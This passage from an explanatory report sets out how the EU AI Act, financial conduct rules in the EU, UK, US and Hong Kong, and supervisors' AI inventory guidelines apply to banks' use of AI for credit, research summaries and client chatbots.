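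- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk. The bank might connect the credit product to applicants' social media posts, which the vendor never planned for or tested.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. This includes general-purpose AI systems.

Changing the purpose takes the least effort because it can be done without changing the model or the software. Suppose the bank's office assistant comes from a supplier that clearly excludes lending in all its materials. A loan team falls behind, so its leader writes a standing instruction telling the assistant to read each application and rate the applicant from A to E. The officers still make the decisions, but they start from the rating.

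The rating is a credit score, which according to the Commission can be a number, a ranking or a label. It evaluates each applicant's finances, so it involves profiling and no exception applies. The officers' involvement doesn't affect the classification. The bank has given the assistant a high-risk purpose and become its provider, quite possibly before its legal department knew about the use.

Once the high-risk rules applied, the bank would need a risk management system, technical documentation, logging, accuracy tests, a quality management system, a conformity assessment and an entry in the EU database. Most banks would presumably stop the practice instead.

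A written instruction that a whole team follows would be difficult to call an accident, but the case is less clear when a single employee pastes in one application out of curiosity. The Act doesn't specify how established a practice must be before the bank has modified the intended purpose. The Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 in May 2026, and this is one of the points they need to clarify.

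The July 2026 amendments changed what the bank can expect from the supplier. Once the bank becomes the provider, the original supplier is no longer the provider of that specific system. The supplier must normally help the bank by providing technical documentation, explaining known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. The supplier does not have to do this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

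The dispute over paragraph 12 therefore affects whether the bank becomes the provider. The third route in Article 25(1) applies only to a system that was not already high-risk. If the supplier's broad marketing had already made the assistant high-risk, the supplier would remain the provider and the bank would be the deployer.

| What the supplier's materials contain | Status of the assistant before the bank's change | Bank's position if staff rate loan applicants |
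|---|---|---|
| A clear exclusion of lending everywhere | Not high-risk | Provider, with no right to the supplier's help |
| Broad claims and nothing about lending | High-risk if paragraph 12 is right | Deployer if paragraph 12 is right, otherwise provider with a right to help |
| An exclusion in the terms, but lending in the advertising | High-risk on the Commission's reading | Probably deployer, and in breach of the supplier's terms |

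The bank is worst off when its supplier has been the most careful. This outcome is defensible because the bank would have ignored a clear warning, but it means the bank's staff, and not just its lawyers, need to know about the exclusions.

A bank that deliberately builds a high-risk system on a licensed model must have a written agreement with the model's supplier under the amended Article 25(4). The agreement must cover the information, technical access and other help the bank needs to comply, which goes beyond the standard information that model providers must give to firms building on their models. Authorities can fine companies for breaching either of these cooperation rules.

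### What the bank owes as a deployer

As the deployer of the credit product and the CV screener, the bank will have its own duties under Article 26. It must:

- use each system according to the provider's instructions
- give human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
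- monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and report serious incidents
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell people when it uses the system to make decisions about them or to help make them

The provider can't carry out most of these duties for the bank. The vendor might design a screen that lets a loan officer reject the system's assessment, but only the bank can give the officer enough time to read the file and make sure the officer isn't penalized for rejecting an assessment.

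Financial institutions already have to follow detailed rules on internal governance, so the Act treats compliance with those rules as meeting the monitoring duty. A bank can also keep the logs with the records that financial law requires. If it becomes a provider, it can meet much of the quality management system requirement through its governance rules too. These provisions don't cover human oversight or input data, so a bank can't rely on its existing governance alone to satisfy Article 26.

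Article 27 also requires some deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use the system. The requirement applies to public bodies, to private firms that provide public services, and to anyone who deploys a system for credit assessment or for life and health insurance. A private bank therefore needs an assessment for its credit product but not for its CV screener.

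The assessment covers how and how often the bank will use the system, who may be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. The bank must report the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules on AI systems. Instead of repeating material from the impact assessment that data protection law often requires, the bank can cross-refer to it.

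The Commission is drafting a template for this. Uuk reports that comments are open until 15 January 2027 and that deployers will have to use the final version. A separate Commission method, for EU-funded AI researchers, shows one way to rate the risks. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that it rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right and doesn't average across rights. This is sensible for lending too, because if the credit product handles personal data carefully but rejects too many applicants from one ethnic group, an average would make the discrimination look milder than it is.

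### Transparency duties for any risk class

Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The bank's chatbot falls under this rule even if it only gives out opening hours.

The Act puts the chatbot rule on the provider, though the trade press sometimes describes it as a duty on deployers, as in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). A bank that built the chatbot and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer, so the duty falls on it either way. If a vendor supplied the chatbot, the bank should at least check that nobody has switched off the notice.

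Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that software can detect. Tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input are exempt. A tool that tidies an adviser's letter may qualify, but one that writes the whole letter from three bullet points probably won't.

Deployers must disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This might cover a market commentary on the bank's public website, so the bank should record who reviewed it. Private letters to clients aren't covered, though financial rules on communications with clients apply separately.

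### Dates and supervisors

The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had come out by then.

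This delay did not affect the transparency duties. They have generally applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Steptoe notes. Providers whose content-generating systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

If a high-risk system of the same type and model was lawfully on the market or in service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules also apply only after a significant change to its design. This gives vendors a reason to launch early, but the exemption may not last long for products that run on language models, because replacing the language model could count as a significant design change. The Act doesn't settle whether it does, so a bank that relies on the exemption should ask the vendor to notify it of such replacements.

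The regulation also divides supervision between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office alone supervises an AI system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. It supervises deployers of such a system only if they belong to that group. An exception applies to financial institutions. Under Article 74(6), the national financial supervisor normally oversees their high-risk systems if the use is directly connected with financial services.

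| System at the bank | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistant from the model's developer | AI Office | National authority |
| Credit product from an independent vendor | National authority | National financial supervisor |
| Credit tool that the bank built on its own model | National financial supervisor | The same supervisor |
| CV screener that the bank built on its own model | Probably the AI Office | Probably the AI Office |

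The last row follows from the wording of the exception, which doesn't seem to cover screening job applicants because that is not directly connected with providing financial services. A bank that trained its own general-purpose model, as few do, could have its lending tool under its usual supervisor and its hiring tool under an office in Brussels, even with the same model in both.

*La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the Commission published its guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July 2026. They appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November, according to InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026). The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission extended the consultation on the classification guidelines to 23 July and promised a final version by the end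 of 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

The Article 25 guidelines don't appear to be final either, and the July regulation added Article 26 to what the Commission's guidelines must cover. Until both sets are final, the bank should note which of its classifications depend on the draft. The exclusion of travel loans and the treatment of general assistants under paragraph 12 are most worth rechecking.

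## When research becomes regulated advice or client communication

Investment advice isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list, but it is one of the most heavily regulated things a bank does. Financial conduct rules apply to what the firm does for a client, whatever tool it uses.

The bank therefore has to track how each research summary is used, because the same few lines can be written as a note for an analyst and later given to a client as advice. Classifying the tool that produced the summary isn't enough to determine the bank's conduct duties.

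### The test for a personal recommendation

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, defines investment advice as giving a client personal recommendations about transactions in financial instruments, whether or not the client asked. Article 9 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, which fills in the detail, sets the test for a personal recommendation. All of these have to be true:

- The firm recommends a course of action. "This fund charges 0.4% a year" is information, while "this fund is the better choice" is a view on what to do.
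- The action concerns a particular financial instrument. Holding counts as well as buying and selling, so an adviser who tells a nervous client to keep a fund has made a recommendation. "Consider small-company shares" names no instrument.
- The recipient is an investor or potential investor, or acts for one.
- The firm presents the recommendation as suitable for that person, or bases it on their circumstances. Either is enough.
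- The firm doesn't issue it exclusively to the public.

Most disputes are about suitability, because a firm can present an investment as suitable without using the word. If an adviser who has known a client for ten years writes "I thought of you when I read this", the client will reasonably assume that the investment fits their needs. A disclaimer at the foot of the letter is unlikely to help when the rest of the letter implies that the investment is recommended.

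The bank still has other duties when a communication falls outside the test. If it tells a client that small-company shares in general would suit her when they wouldn't, it hasn't recommended a particular instrument, but it could still breach its duties to act in her best interests and not to mislead her.

### One summary, four readers

Suppose the model summarises a broker's report on Norvia, a fictional heat pump maker whose shares cost €40. The broker rates the shares a buy for investors who can wait five years, sets a target price of €48 and warns that a single customer provides a third of the company's revenue. The model's summary reads: "Buy. Target €48, 20% above today's price. Strong demand for heat pumps." It omits the five-year condition and the warning about relying on one customer.

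| Condition | Analyst's summary | Adviser's letter | Published research | Chatbot's answer to a client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends an action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Concerns a particular instrument | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Addresses someone as an investor | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Presented as suitable, or based on the person's circumstances | No | Yes | No | Depends on the conversation and the data |
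| Goes to someone other than the public at large | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Personal recommendation?** | No | Yes | No | Often |

A bank analyst uses a three-sentence summary to decide whether to spend an hour reading the full report. This creates no client duty because nobody outside the bank relies on the summary. The bank still needs sound systems and controls, as it does for all its work.

An adviser then pastes the summary into a letter to a client who retires next year, and adds that the shares "could work well for your savings". The letter is a client communication, so it has to be fair, clear and not misleading. It fails that test because it mentions the possible gain and leaves out the risks.

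The letter is also a personal recommendation, so the bank has to assess suitability. It must know the client's experience, finances, ability to bear losses, objectives and tolerance for risk, and the recommendation must fit all of them. Before the trade, the bank must give a retail client a suitability report explaining why the advice fits. The bank must record when it gave the advice, which instrument it recommended and what the report contained. The missing five-year condition matters most here, because the adviser would have seen from it that the shares were probably wrong for someone about to retire.

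The answer is less clear if the adviser sends the summary with only the words "you asked for the latest on Norvia", because the bank has then passed on a general opinion without linking it to the client's needs. But if advisers look through clients' files to choose who receives such summaries, that choice may count as considering the clients' circumstances.

### Research for clients has its own rules

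Now the bank publishes the summary on its website as investment research. It isn't a personal recommendation, because it goes only to the public, but other duties apply. Under MiFID II, analysts generally can't trade in Norvia's shares until readers have had a reasonable chance to act on the research, and the bank can't promise Norvia favourable coverage. If the bank publicly recommends a share without meeting these independence rules, it must label the text as a marketing communication.

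The EU's Market Abuse Regulation adds duties for public investment recommendations. The bank has to give the names and job titles of the people who produced the recommendation, separate facts from opinions and disclose conflicts of interest, including a position of more than 0.5% of the company's share capital. A language model can't be listed as one of those people, so an analyst has to put their name to the €48 and be able to explain it.

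When the bank publishes a summary of someone else's recommendation, it must also say that it is a summary and name the original. If the bank substantially alters the recommendation, it takes on the producer's duties for the altered part. People writing summaries seldom turn a "hold" into a "buy" by accident, but a language model can, and the error can go unnoticed because the sentence reads well. The bank would then have produced a new recommendation unintentionally.

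### When the chatbot answers a named client

Finally, a client logs in to the bank's website and asks the chatbot whether she should buy Norvia. The chatbot replies that the bank's analysts rate the shares a buy. If the model also had her account balance and risk profile and used them, the answer is based on her circumstances even if it doesn't mention them. Whether the reply is a personal recommendation can therefore depend on what data the bank's engineers had already connected to the model, even when the wording is the same.

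A chatbot with no access to client records can still give advice, because clients volunteer information. If a client writes that she is 70 and needs the money next spring, the model has information about her circumstances, and a reply that recommends buying is very likely to be advice.

A bank can't recommend anything until it has the information it needs to assess suitability. It must also provide the suitability report in a durable medium, meaning a form that the client can store and reread unchanged. A chat window that clears at logout doesn't qualify. If the chatbot isn't set up to meet both requirements, it should refer the client to an adviser instead of making a recommendation.

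It is hard to keep a chatbot from giving advice. A chatbot that lists the fees of four funds in order is giving information. But if a client asks which of the four is best for her and the chatbot gives the same list, she may well take the top entry as its recommendation. The bank can't settle such cases by describing the chatbot as "information only", so it has to test realistic conversations and assess what clients would understand.

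### Hong Kong's circular

The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), Hong Kong's securities regulator, generally considers it high-risk to use a generative language model to provide investment research to investors or clients, as it does for investment recommendations and advice. Bad output could lead a firm to recommend unsuitable products or misinform investors. The SFC's circular of 12 November 2024, which ComplianceDirect reprinted in a newsletter, applies to licensed firms that use these models in their regulated activities, even if an outside supplier provides the model.

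Whether a use is high-risk depends on the audience as well as the content. A summary that the bank gives to clients as research is among the SFC's examples of high-risk uses, but the same summary for the bank's own analyst is not. Research that an analyst writes from AI summaries falls between these cases. Mistakes in the summaries can still reach clients even though the analyst is the author, so the cautious course is to treat the whole process as high-risk.

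For high-risk uses, the SFC expects firms to take extra measures, including:

- validating and monitoring the model so that its factual accuracy is good enough for the use
- having a person check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user
- testing whether the output holds up when the wording of the prompt changes
- telling clients, each time they interact with the model, that they are dealing with AI and that its output may be wrong

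To test the Norvia chatbot, the bank could ask "Is Norvia a good buy?" and "Should I get into Norvia?" and compare the answers. The SFC also wants firms to test the entire process from user input to final output, including any document search and content filters. Firms should keep testing high-risk uses even when a person checks the output.

If a bank lets a model search its product documents, Hong Kong's SFC counts that as model development, though it doesn't make the bank a model provider under the EU's AI Act. The bank should then, where practicable, separate the staff who build the tool from those who validate and approve it. A firm that uses an off-the-shelf product and changes only basic settings doesn't have to meet the development requirements, but it still has to validate and monitor the product.

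*Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI*, a note by the law firm A&O Shearman, calls a blanket requirement for a human check impractical for some high-risk uses, such as monitoring staff communications, and suggests there is room for case-by-case flexibility.

The circular supports that reading only in general terms. Firms may apply its requirements in proportion to the risk of the specific use, and the SFC promised a pragmatic approach to firms that needed time to update their procedures. Neither point exempts a chatbot that gives live investment advice, which the SFC itself gives as an example of a high-risk use. A firm that wants to run one without a person checking each answer should ask the SFC first. Firms must already notify the SFC of significant changes to their business and services, and it encourages them to discuss high-risk plans early, according to Debevoise's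 *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong's SFC* (2024).

The SFC softened its language somewhat when it addressed AI agents in November 2026. Its chief executive, Julia Leung, called human review of every intermediate step impractical, according to 金融界's *梁凤仪：香港金融中介机构应用AI规模及速度日渐提升 将按情况就代理型AI的采用提供额外指引* (2026). Leung suggested that firms first give agents more freedom in reversible, low-impact work such as back-office processes. She wanted stricter safeguards for advising clients, making portfolio decisions and executing trades. Her remark about intermediate steps is therefore not clear permission to drop the check on the final answer to a client.

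The SFC has reason to revisit the question soon. In July and August 2026, it surveyed 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed affiliates in Hong Kong. *首份AI应用调查，香港证监会划四大监管重点，AI不能替人背锅* (证券时报, 2026, in Chinese) reports that 30% of the institutions already used agents in their operations and another 25% were piloting them. Srinivasan (2026) reports in *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption* that the new guidance will be based on principles and keep humans accountable throughout the workflow.

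### The European Union: automation changes nothing

Under Article 54 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, which contains detailed MiFID II rules, the investment firm is responsible for assessing suitability, and using an automated or semi-automated system to make the recommendation doesn't reduce that responsibility. "Semi-automated" is broad enough to cover an adviser who edits a model's draft.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national securities regulators, issued a statement on AI on 30 May 2024. ESMA (2024) expects firms that use AI in services to retail clients to comply with MiFID II's existing rules on organisation and conduct, and to act in the client's best interest. FX News Group's *ESMA issues guidance to firms using AI in investment services* reports that the statement also says management bodies remain responsible for the firm's decisions,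 whether people or AI tools make them.

ESMA also considered staff who use public chatbots without senior management's approval. If an adviser pastes a client's question into a free chatbot at home and sends the client the answer, the bank has still given the advice. The bank may have no record of how the adviser arrived at that advice, which will make a complaint harder to answer. ESMA expects firms to keep records of how they use AI in investment services and of related client complaints.

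ESMA's statement *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) created no new duties. ESMA described the spread of AI as still in its initial phase, which was reasonable in May 2024. But a bank that starts from the statement today will find much more about responsibility and testing than about when a conversation becomes advice.

### The United Kingdom: a boundary with a new middle zone

The UK kept the MiFID test for a personal recommendation when it left the EU. For most firms that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has authorised, regulated advice on investments means a personal recommendation. For companies without authorisation, an opinion on the merits of buying a particular investment can count as regulated advice even if it isn't personal. So a technology company that offers its own investing chatbot may need authorisation for answers that a bank could give as general research.

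Since April 2026, UK firms with the FCA's permission have also been able to offer targeted support, which means suggesting a product or course of action designed for a group of people with common characteristics. For example, a firm might suggest an investment account to customers who have large cash savings and no expensive debts. The firm defines the groups and suggestions in advance, and must make clear to customers that the suggestion isn't individual advice.

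A chatbot could probably deliver targeted support by asking a few sorting questions and then giving the suggestion the firm wrote for the customer's group. But language models tend to adapt their answers to the person, which is a disadvantage here. If a customer mentions that she is paying for her daughter's wedding in June and the chatbot adjusts the suggestion, it may have given advice without a suitability assessment.

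The Consumer Duty covers much of the communication that falls short of regulated advice. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm and communicating in a way customers can understand. A bank whose chatbot stated every fact about a fund correctly could still breach the duty if the bank knew that customers kept mistaking the fund for a savings account. Firms must also monitor outcomes, so the bank would need to look at what customers did after talking to the chatbot.

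Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a named senior manager is also accountable for each main area of the business and must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches there. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's reminder that obligations stay with the firm and its senior managers when the firm uses AI agents.

That reminder accompanied the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports the FCA's warning that agents can blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity. The FCA was mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Some products may need authorisation at launch, while others may come within regulation as they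 develop. The bank should therefore recheck the boundary whenever it gives a research assistant a new ability, even if the underlying model hasn't changed.

### The United States: a recommendation needn't be personal

Regulation Best Interest, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, applies when a broker recommends a securities transaction or investment strategy to a retail customer. When making the recommendation, the broker must act in the customer's best interest and not put its own interests first. It must disclose the main facts about the relationship, take reasonable care, deal with conflicts of interest and maintain compliance procedures.

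The SEC has not defined "recommendation" and looks at the facts of each case, such as whether a message could reasonably be seen as a call to action. The more a message is tailored to an individual, the more likely it is to be a recommendation, and it can be one even if the broker doesn't present it as suitable. The letter that only passes on "the latest on Norvia" is riskier in New York than in Dublin because the word "Buy" looks like a call to action. Investment advisers, whom the SEC regulates separately from brokers, owe their clients a fiduciary duty.

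The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees US brokers under the SEC, also regulates communications. Under its Rule 2210, a written message to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days is correspondence. A message to more than 25 in that period is a retail communication, which a registered principal (a qualified supervisor) generally has to approve before use. If an adviser sends the Norvia letter to 20 clients on 1 March and the same letter to six more on 20 March, it has 26 recipients and needs that approval.

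This scheme is hard to apply to chatbots, because 26 clients who ask about Norvia may get 26 different answers. FINRA has told firms that a chatbot's messages can be correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on their nature and how many people receive them. A principal can't approve the answers in advance, because the model writes each one when a client asks. The firm could limit the chatbot to texts that a principal has approved, or ask FINRA whether it may supervise the answers as correspondence.

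FINRA Rule 3110 requires each firm to supervise its business through written procedures, including reviews of correspondence. In Regulatory Notice 24-09 of June 2024, FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. If a firm uses a generative AI model in supervision, for example to review advisers' emails, its procedures should address the model's reliability and accuracy. The bank should notice when it uses the same model to draft and check letters, since the model may miss its own mistakes.

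In its 2026 oversight report, published on 9 December 2025, FINRA found that firms used generative AI mostly to summarise and extract information. Its suggestions included logging prompts and outputs, tracking which model version the firm used and having people review outputs. A bank with those records could show whether the model or the adviser left out the five-year condition.

DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) stresses that firms may have to update their written supervisory procedures as their use of technology changes. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) gives practical advice, such as providing staff with approved AI tools so that they have less reason to use unapproved ones.

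Under the SEC's Regulation Analyst Certification, a broker's research report for clients must also include the analyst's statement that the report accurately reflects their personal views. An analyst who signs a model-drafted report without having formed a view on Norvia would be certifying a false statement, even if every figure in the report were correct.

| | EU | UK | US brokers | Hong Kong |
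|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the advice duties | Personal recommendation | Personal recommendation, with separate rules for targeted support | Recommendation to a retail customer | Recommendation or solicitation |
| Main duty to the client | Suitability | Suitability and the Consumer Duty | Best interest | Suitability |
| Approval before a message goes out | No general requirement | No general requirement | Principal's approval for most retail communications | Human check for high-risk AI uses |
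| Who answers for the output | Firm and its management body | Firm and named senior managers | Firm, through its supervisory system | Firm and its senior management |

A bank with clients in several of these places could adopt the strictest entry in each row, but that would make a UK chatbot wait for a human check that the FCA doesn't generally require. It is usually cheaper to record the client's country for each deployment and apply that country's rules.

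### Whether technology-neutral rules are enough

Most of these duties come from rules that apply whether or not a firm uses AI. The FCA has consistently defended this approach. BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* reports that the FCA told the House of Commons Treasury Committee it would remain technology-neutral and rely on existing frameworks such as the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime.

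An advantage of this approach is that a firm can't escape a duty by changing its software. Rules written for a specific technology have to define it, which has proved difficult. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest when firms use predictive analytics to influence investors. Critics objected that its definition was broad enough to cover ordinary spreadsheets, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

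Firms complain, however, that they can't tell how the neutral rules apply. The Treasury Committee took up the complaint in its report of 20 January, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). It had received 84 written submissions and correspondence from six large AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The committee concluded that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were exposing the public to potentially serious harm. Maddock-Jones, in *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets*, describes firms as having "little practical clarity".

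BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* reports that the Treasury Committee criticised a "wait and see" approach. The committee wanted the FCA to explain in detail, before 2027, what the consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI and how well senior managers should understand the technology. It also worried about unregulated financial advice from tools such as ChatGPT, according to SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms* (2026). Better guidance for banks would do little about that, because the developers of such tools may not be authorised firms.

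Industry is divided on how much the regulator should clarify. In its submission, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, the financial services lobby group TheCityUK asked for clarity on specific uses, particularly where supply chains include unregulated technology companies. Some of its members wanted non-binding worked examples. Others thought the FCA should clarify only well-evidenced problems, perhaps because firms tend to treat a supervisor's published examples as rules.

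The regulators' replies to the committee came out on 16 April 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The FCA had also commissioned the Mills Review of AI in retail finance. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the reviewers called the UK's principles-based framework a "credible foundation" but saw system-wide risks that supervising firms individually would miss. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* explains that the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime would stay unchanged, while the FCA would review the boundary of regulation within three to six months.

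The FCA published the promised guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October. It gives examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision, contacts with industry and testing programmes. In LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), lawyers at Latham & Watkins list three main areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. They advise firms to compare each AI use with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations.

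The FCA met the committee's deadline, and its examples should help firms judge what good governance looks like. But the advice boundary isn't one of the three headline areas, and in November the FCA still left firms to work out which of an agent's activities need authorisation. Every regulator here has been clear that its rules apply to AI, so the complaint is weak as an argument that they don't. It is much stronger on two practical questions: when a conversation becomes advice, and how much checking is enough for a senior manager who can't inspect the model. More worked examples would help with both, and the FCA could publish them without writing separate rules for AI.

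### Enforcement so far

The best-known cases concern firms' claims about their own AI. Lawyers call false claims of this kind "AI washing". In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. It found that Delphia had told investors it used clients' data in AI that could help predict successful companies, although it had no such capability, and that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

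These cases relied on existing law and would have been much the same if the firms had lied about a famous stock-picker. They still affect the bank's advisers, because an adviser who writes "our AI checks every investment for you" in a client letter is making a claim the bank must be able to prove.

An older case is more closely related to the output of an automated system. In 2018 the SEC found that Wealthfront, an automated investment adviser, had told clients it would monitor their accounts for wash sales, trades that can cancel a tax benefit, but had not done so. Wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts enrolled in its tax strategy. Wealthfront paid $250,000, again without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC could prove the failure by comparing a written promise with trading records. A chatbot's bad advice would be harder to prove if the firm hadn't kept the conversation.

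In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer and ordered the airline to compensate him. The decision doesn't bind financial regulators, but a bank that made the same argument would also have to overcome rules that already make it responsible for its communications.

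UK cases may follow. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect tougher supervision and enforcement after the FCA found failings in how more than 200 financial companies use AI. These lawyers have an interest in selling advice on the subject, but firms can no longer argue that the FCA hasn't told them what poor practice looks like.

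## Keeping an inventory of AI uses

The bank can apply these rules only to uses it knows about. If a loan team starts rating applicants with the office assistant and tells nobody, no lawyer will check whether the bank has become the provider of a high-risk system.

The AI Act doesn't require private deployers to keep a general register of their AI uses, though a bank would struggle to oversee its high-risk systems without a list of them. Financial supervisors ask for a list more directly. Singapore's draft guidelines called for an inventory of AI "use cases, systems or models", while supervisors in the US, the UK and Canada start from models. A list of models works well for credit scorecards, which usually do one job each, but badly for an assistant that thousands of people use for different things.

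### Singapore's guidelines

In mid-2024 MAS reviewed how selected banks managed AI model risks, and published its observations that December. The banks mostly used generative AI to help staff and kept it away from direct dealings with customers. Their inventories recorded details such as the approved scope of use, and their risk ratings drew on impact, complexity and reliance. MAS later included those three factors in its draft guidelines.

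Under the November 2025 draft, as Baker McKenzie describes it, firms had to identify AI in all relevant business areas and keep an accurate, up-to-date inventory of it. They also had to rate its risk materiality both before any controls (inherent risk) and with controls in place (residual risk). Tools that only follow predefined rules didn't count as AI. Firms that hadn't made AI an integrated part of their business needed only basic policies on its use.

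The final guidelines still let firms tailor their approach to their own risk profile, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The clearest change since the draft is the timetable. MAS had proposed 12 months for everything. ASIFMA asked it to consider phases, with more time for complex areas such as the inventory, and MAS adopted phases. The 2027 phase covers oversight and risk management systems, and the 2028 phase covers life-cycle controls and capability, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules.

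The draft treated the inventory as part of the risk management systems, so the inventory is probably due in 2027. If so, ASIFMA got the phased implementation it asked for but no extra time for the inventory. Putting the inventory first is sensible, since a firm can't test or monitor uses it hasn't found.

MAS seems to have conceded less on suppliers. Most of ASIFMA's members wanted the guidelines to cover only AI that a firm buys, not AI that suppliers use in their own operations. But CNA reported that firms are accountable for third parties' AI too, so a bank in Singapore should list a debt collection agency that uses AI to decide which borrowers to call, even though the bank never bought the software. ASIFMA has a point that a firm can't apply every control to a system it neither configures nor sees, but the bank can still record what the service does, whom it affects and which questions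 the supplier has refused to answer.

AI agents are also in scope. Tan reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 about what further guidance on agents would be useful. Until then, firms have to decide for themselves how to list agents.

ASIFMA also wanted firms to complete every field for higher-risk uses and only a minimal set for the rest. This is reasonable, because requiring a 40-field form for a meeting summariser would mainly discourage staff from registering uses. The minimal set still has to include the purpose, the users and the people affected, because nobody can check whether a low rating was correct without them.

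In March 2026, MAS published an AI risk management toolkit written by the MindForge consortium, which Digital Policy Alert describes as 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other organisations. The toolkit covers traditional, generative and agentic AI, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* explains that one of the detailed handbook's four sections covers identifying AI, rating its materiality and building an inventory, and that case studies from participating institutions support the handbook. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* also describes a shorter executive handbook for firms at different levels of AI maturity.

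The handbooks are useful because people who run inventories helped write them. But those people were describing work that supervisors will later judge, so a firm shouldn't treat the handbooks as an independent standard. The detailed handbook also follows the draft guidelines, so firms need to compare it with the final version.

### Model inventories in the US, the UK and Canada

US banks have kept model inventories for years. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, suggested recording each model's purpose, actual use, restrictions, inputs, outputs, responsible staff and validation dates. Most of those fields also apply to AI uses.

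The newer US guidance, SR 26-2 of April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI, so a US bank has to decide whether to list its language models in its existing model inventory, a separate one or neither. Leaving them out of both would be a mistake, because other laws still apply to how the bank uses them. For example, a lender that turns down a consumer must generally be able to give the main reasons, whether a scorecard or a language model did the assessment.

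The exclusion is hardest to apply when the two kinds of model work together. Suppose a language model reads payslips and passes each applicant's income to a conventional credit scorecard. SR 26-2 covers the scorecard but not the language model. If the language model misreads a bonus as monthly salary, the scorecard will produce a wrong score even though its formula is correct. The bank should link the two models' inventory records so that whoever validates the scorecard knows where the income figure comes from.

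The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, set out its model-risk principles in SS1/23. They have applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. SS1/23 defines models to include methods with qualitative outputs, so the definition can cover a language model that writes text. Banks have to sort their models into tiers by materiality and complexity.

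Guideline E-23, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, applies to all federally regulated financial institutions from 1 May 2027 and expressly includes AI and machine learning. Ratings can reflect a model's business purpose, autonomy and effect on customers, which brings them closer to rating the use.

| | Main thing to list | Generative AI | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
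| Singapore | AI use cases, systems or models (draft wording) | Included | October 2027, probably |
| US, SR 26-2 | Models | Excluded | April 2026 |
| UK, SS1/23 | Models | Included if it meets the definition of a model | May 2024 |
| Canada, E-23 | Models | Included | May 2027 |

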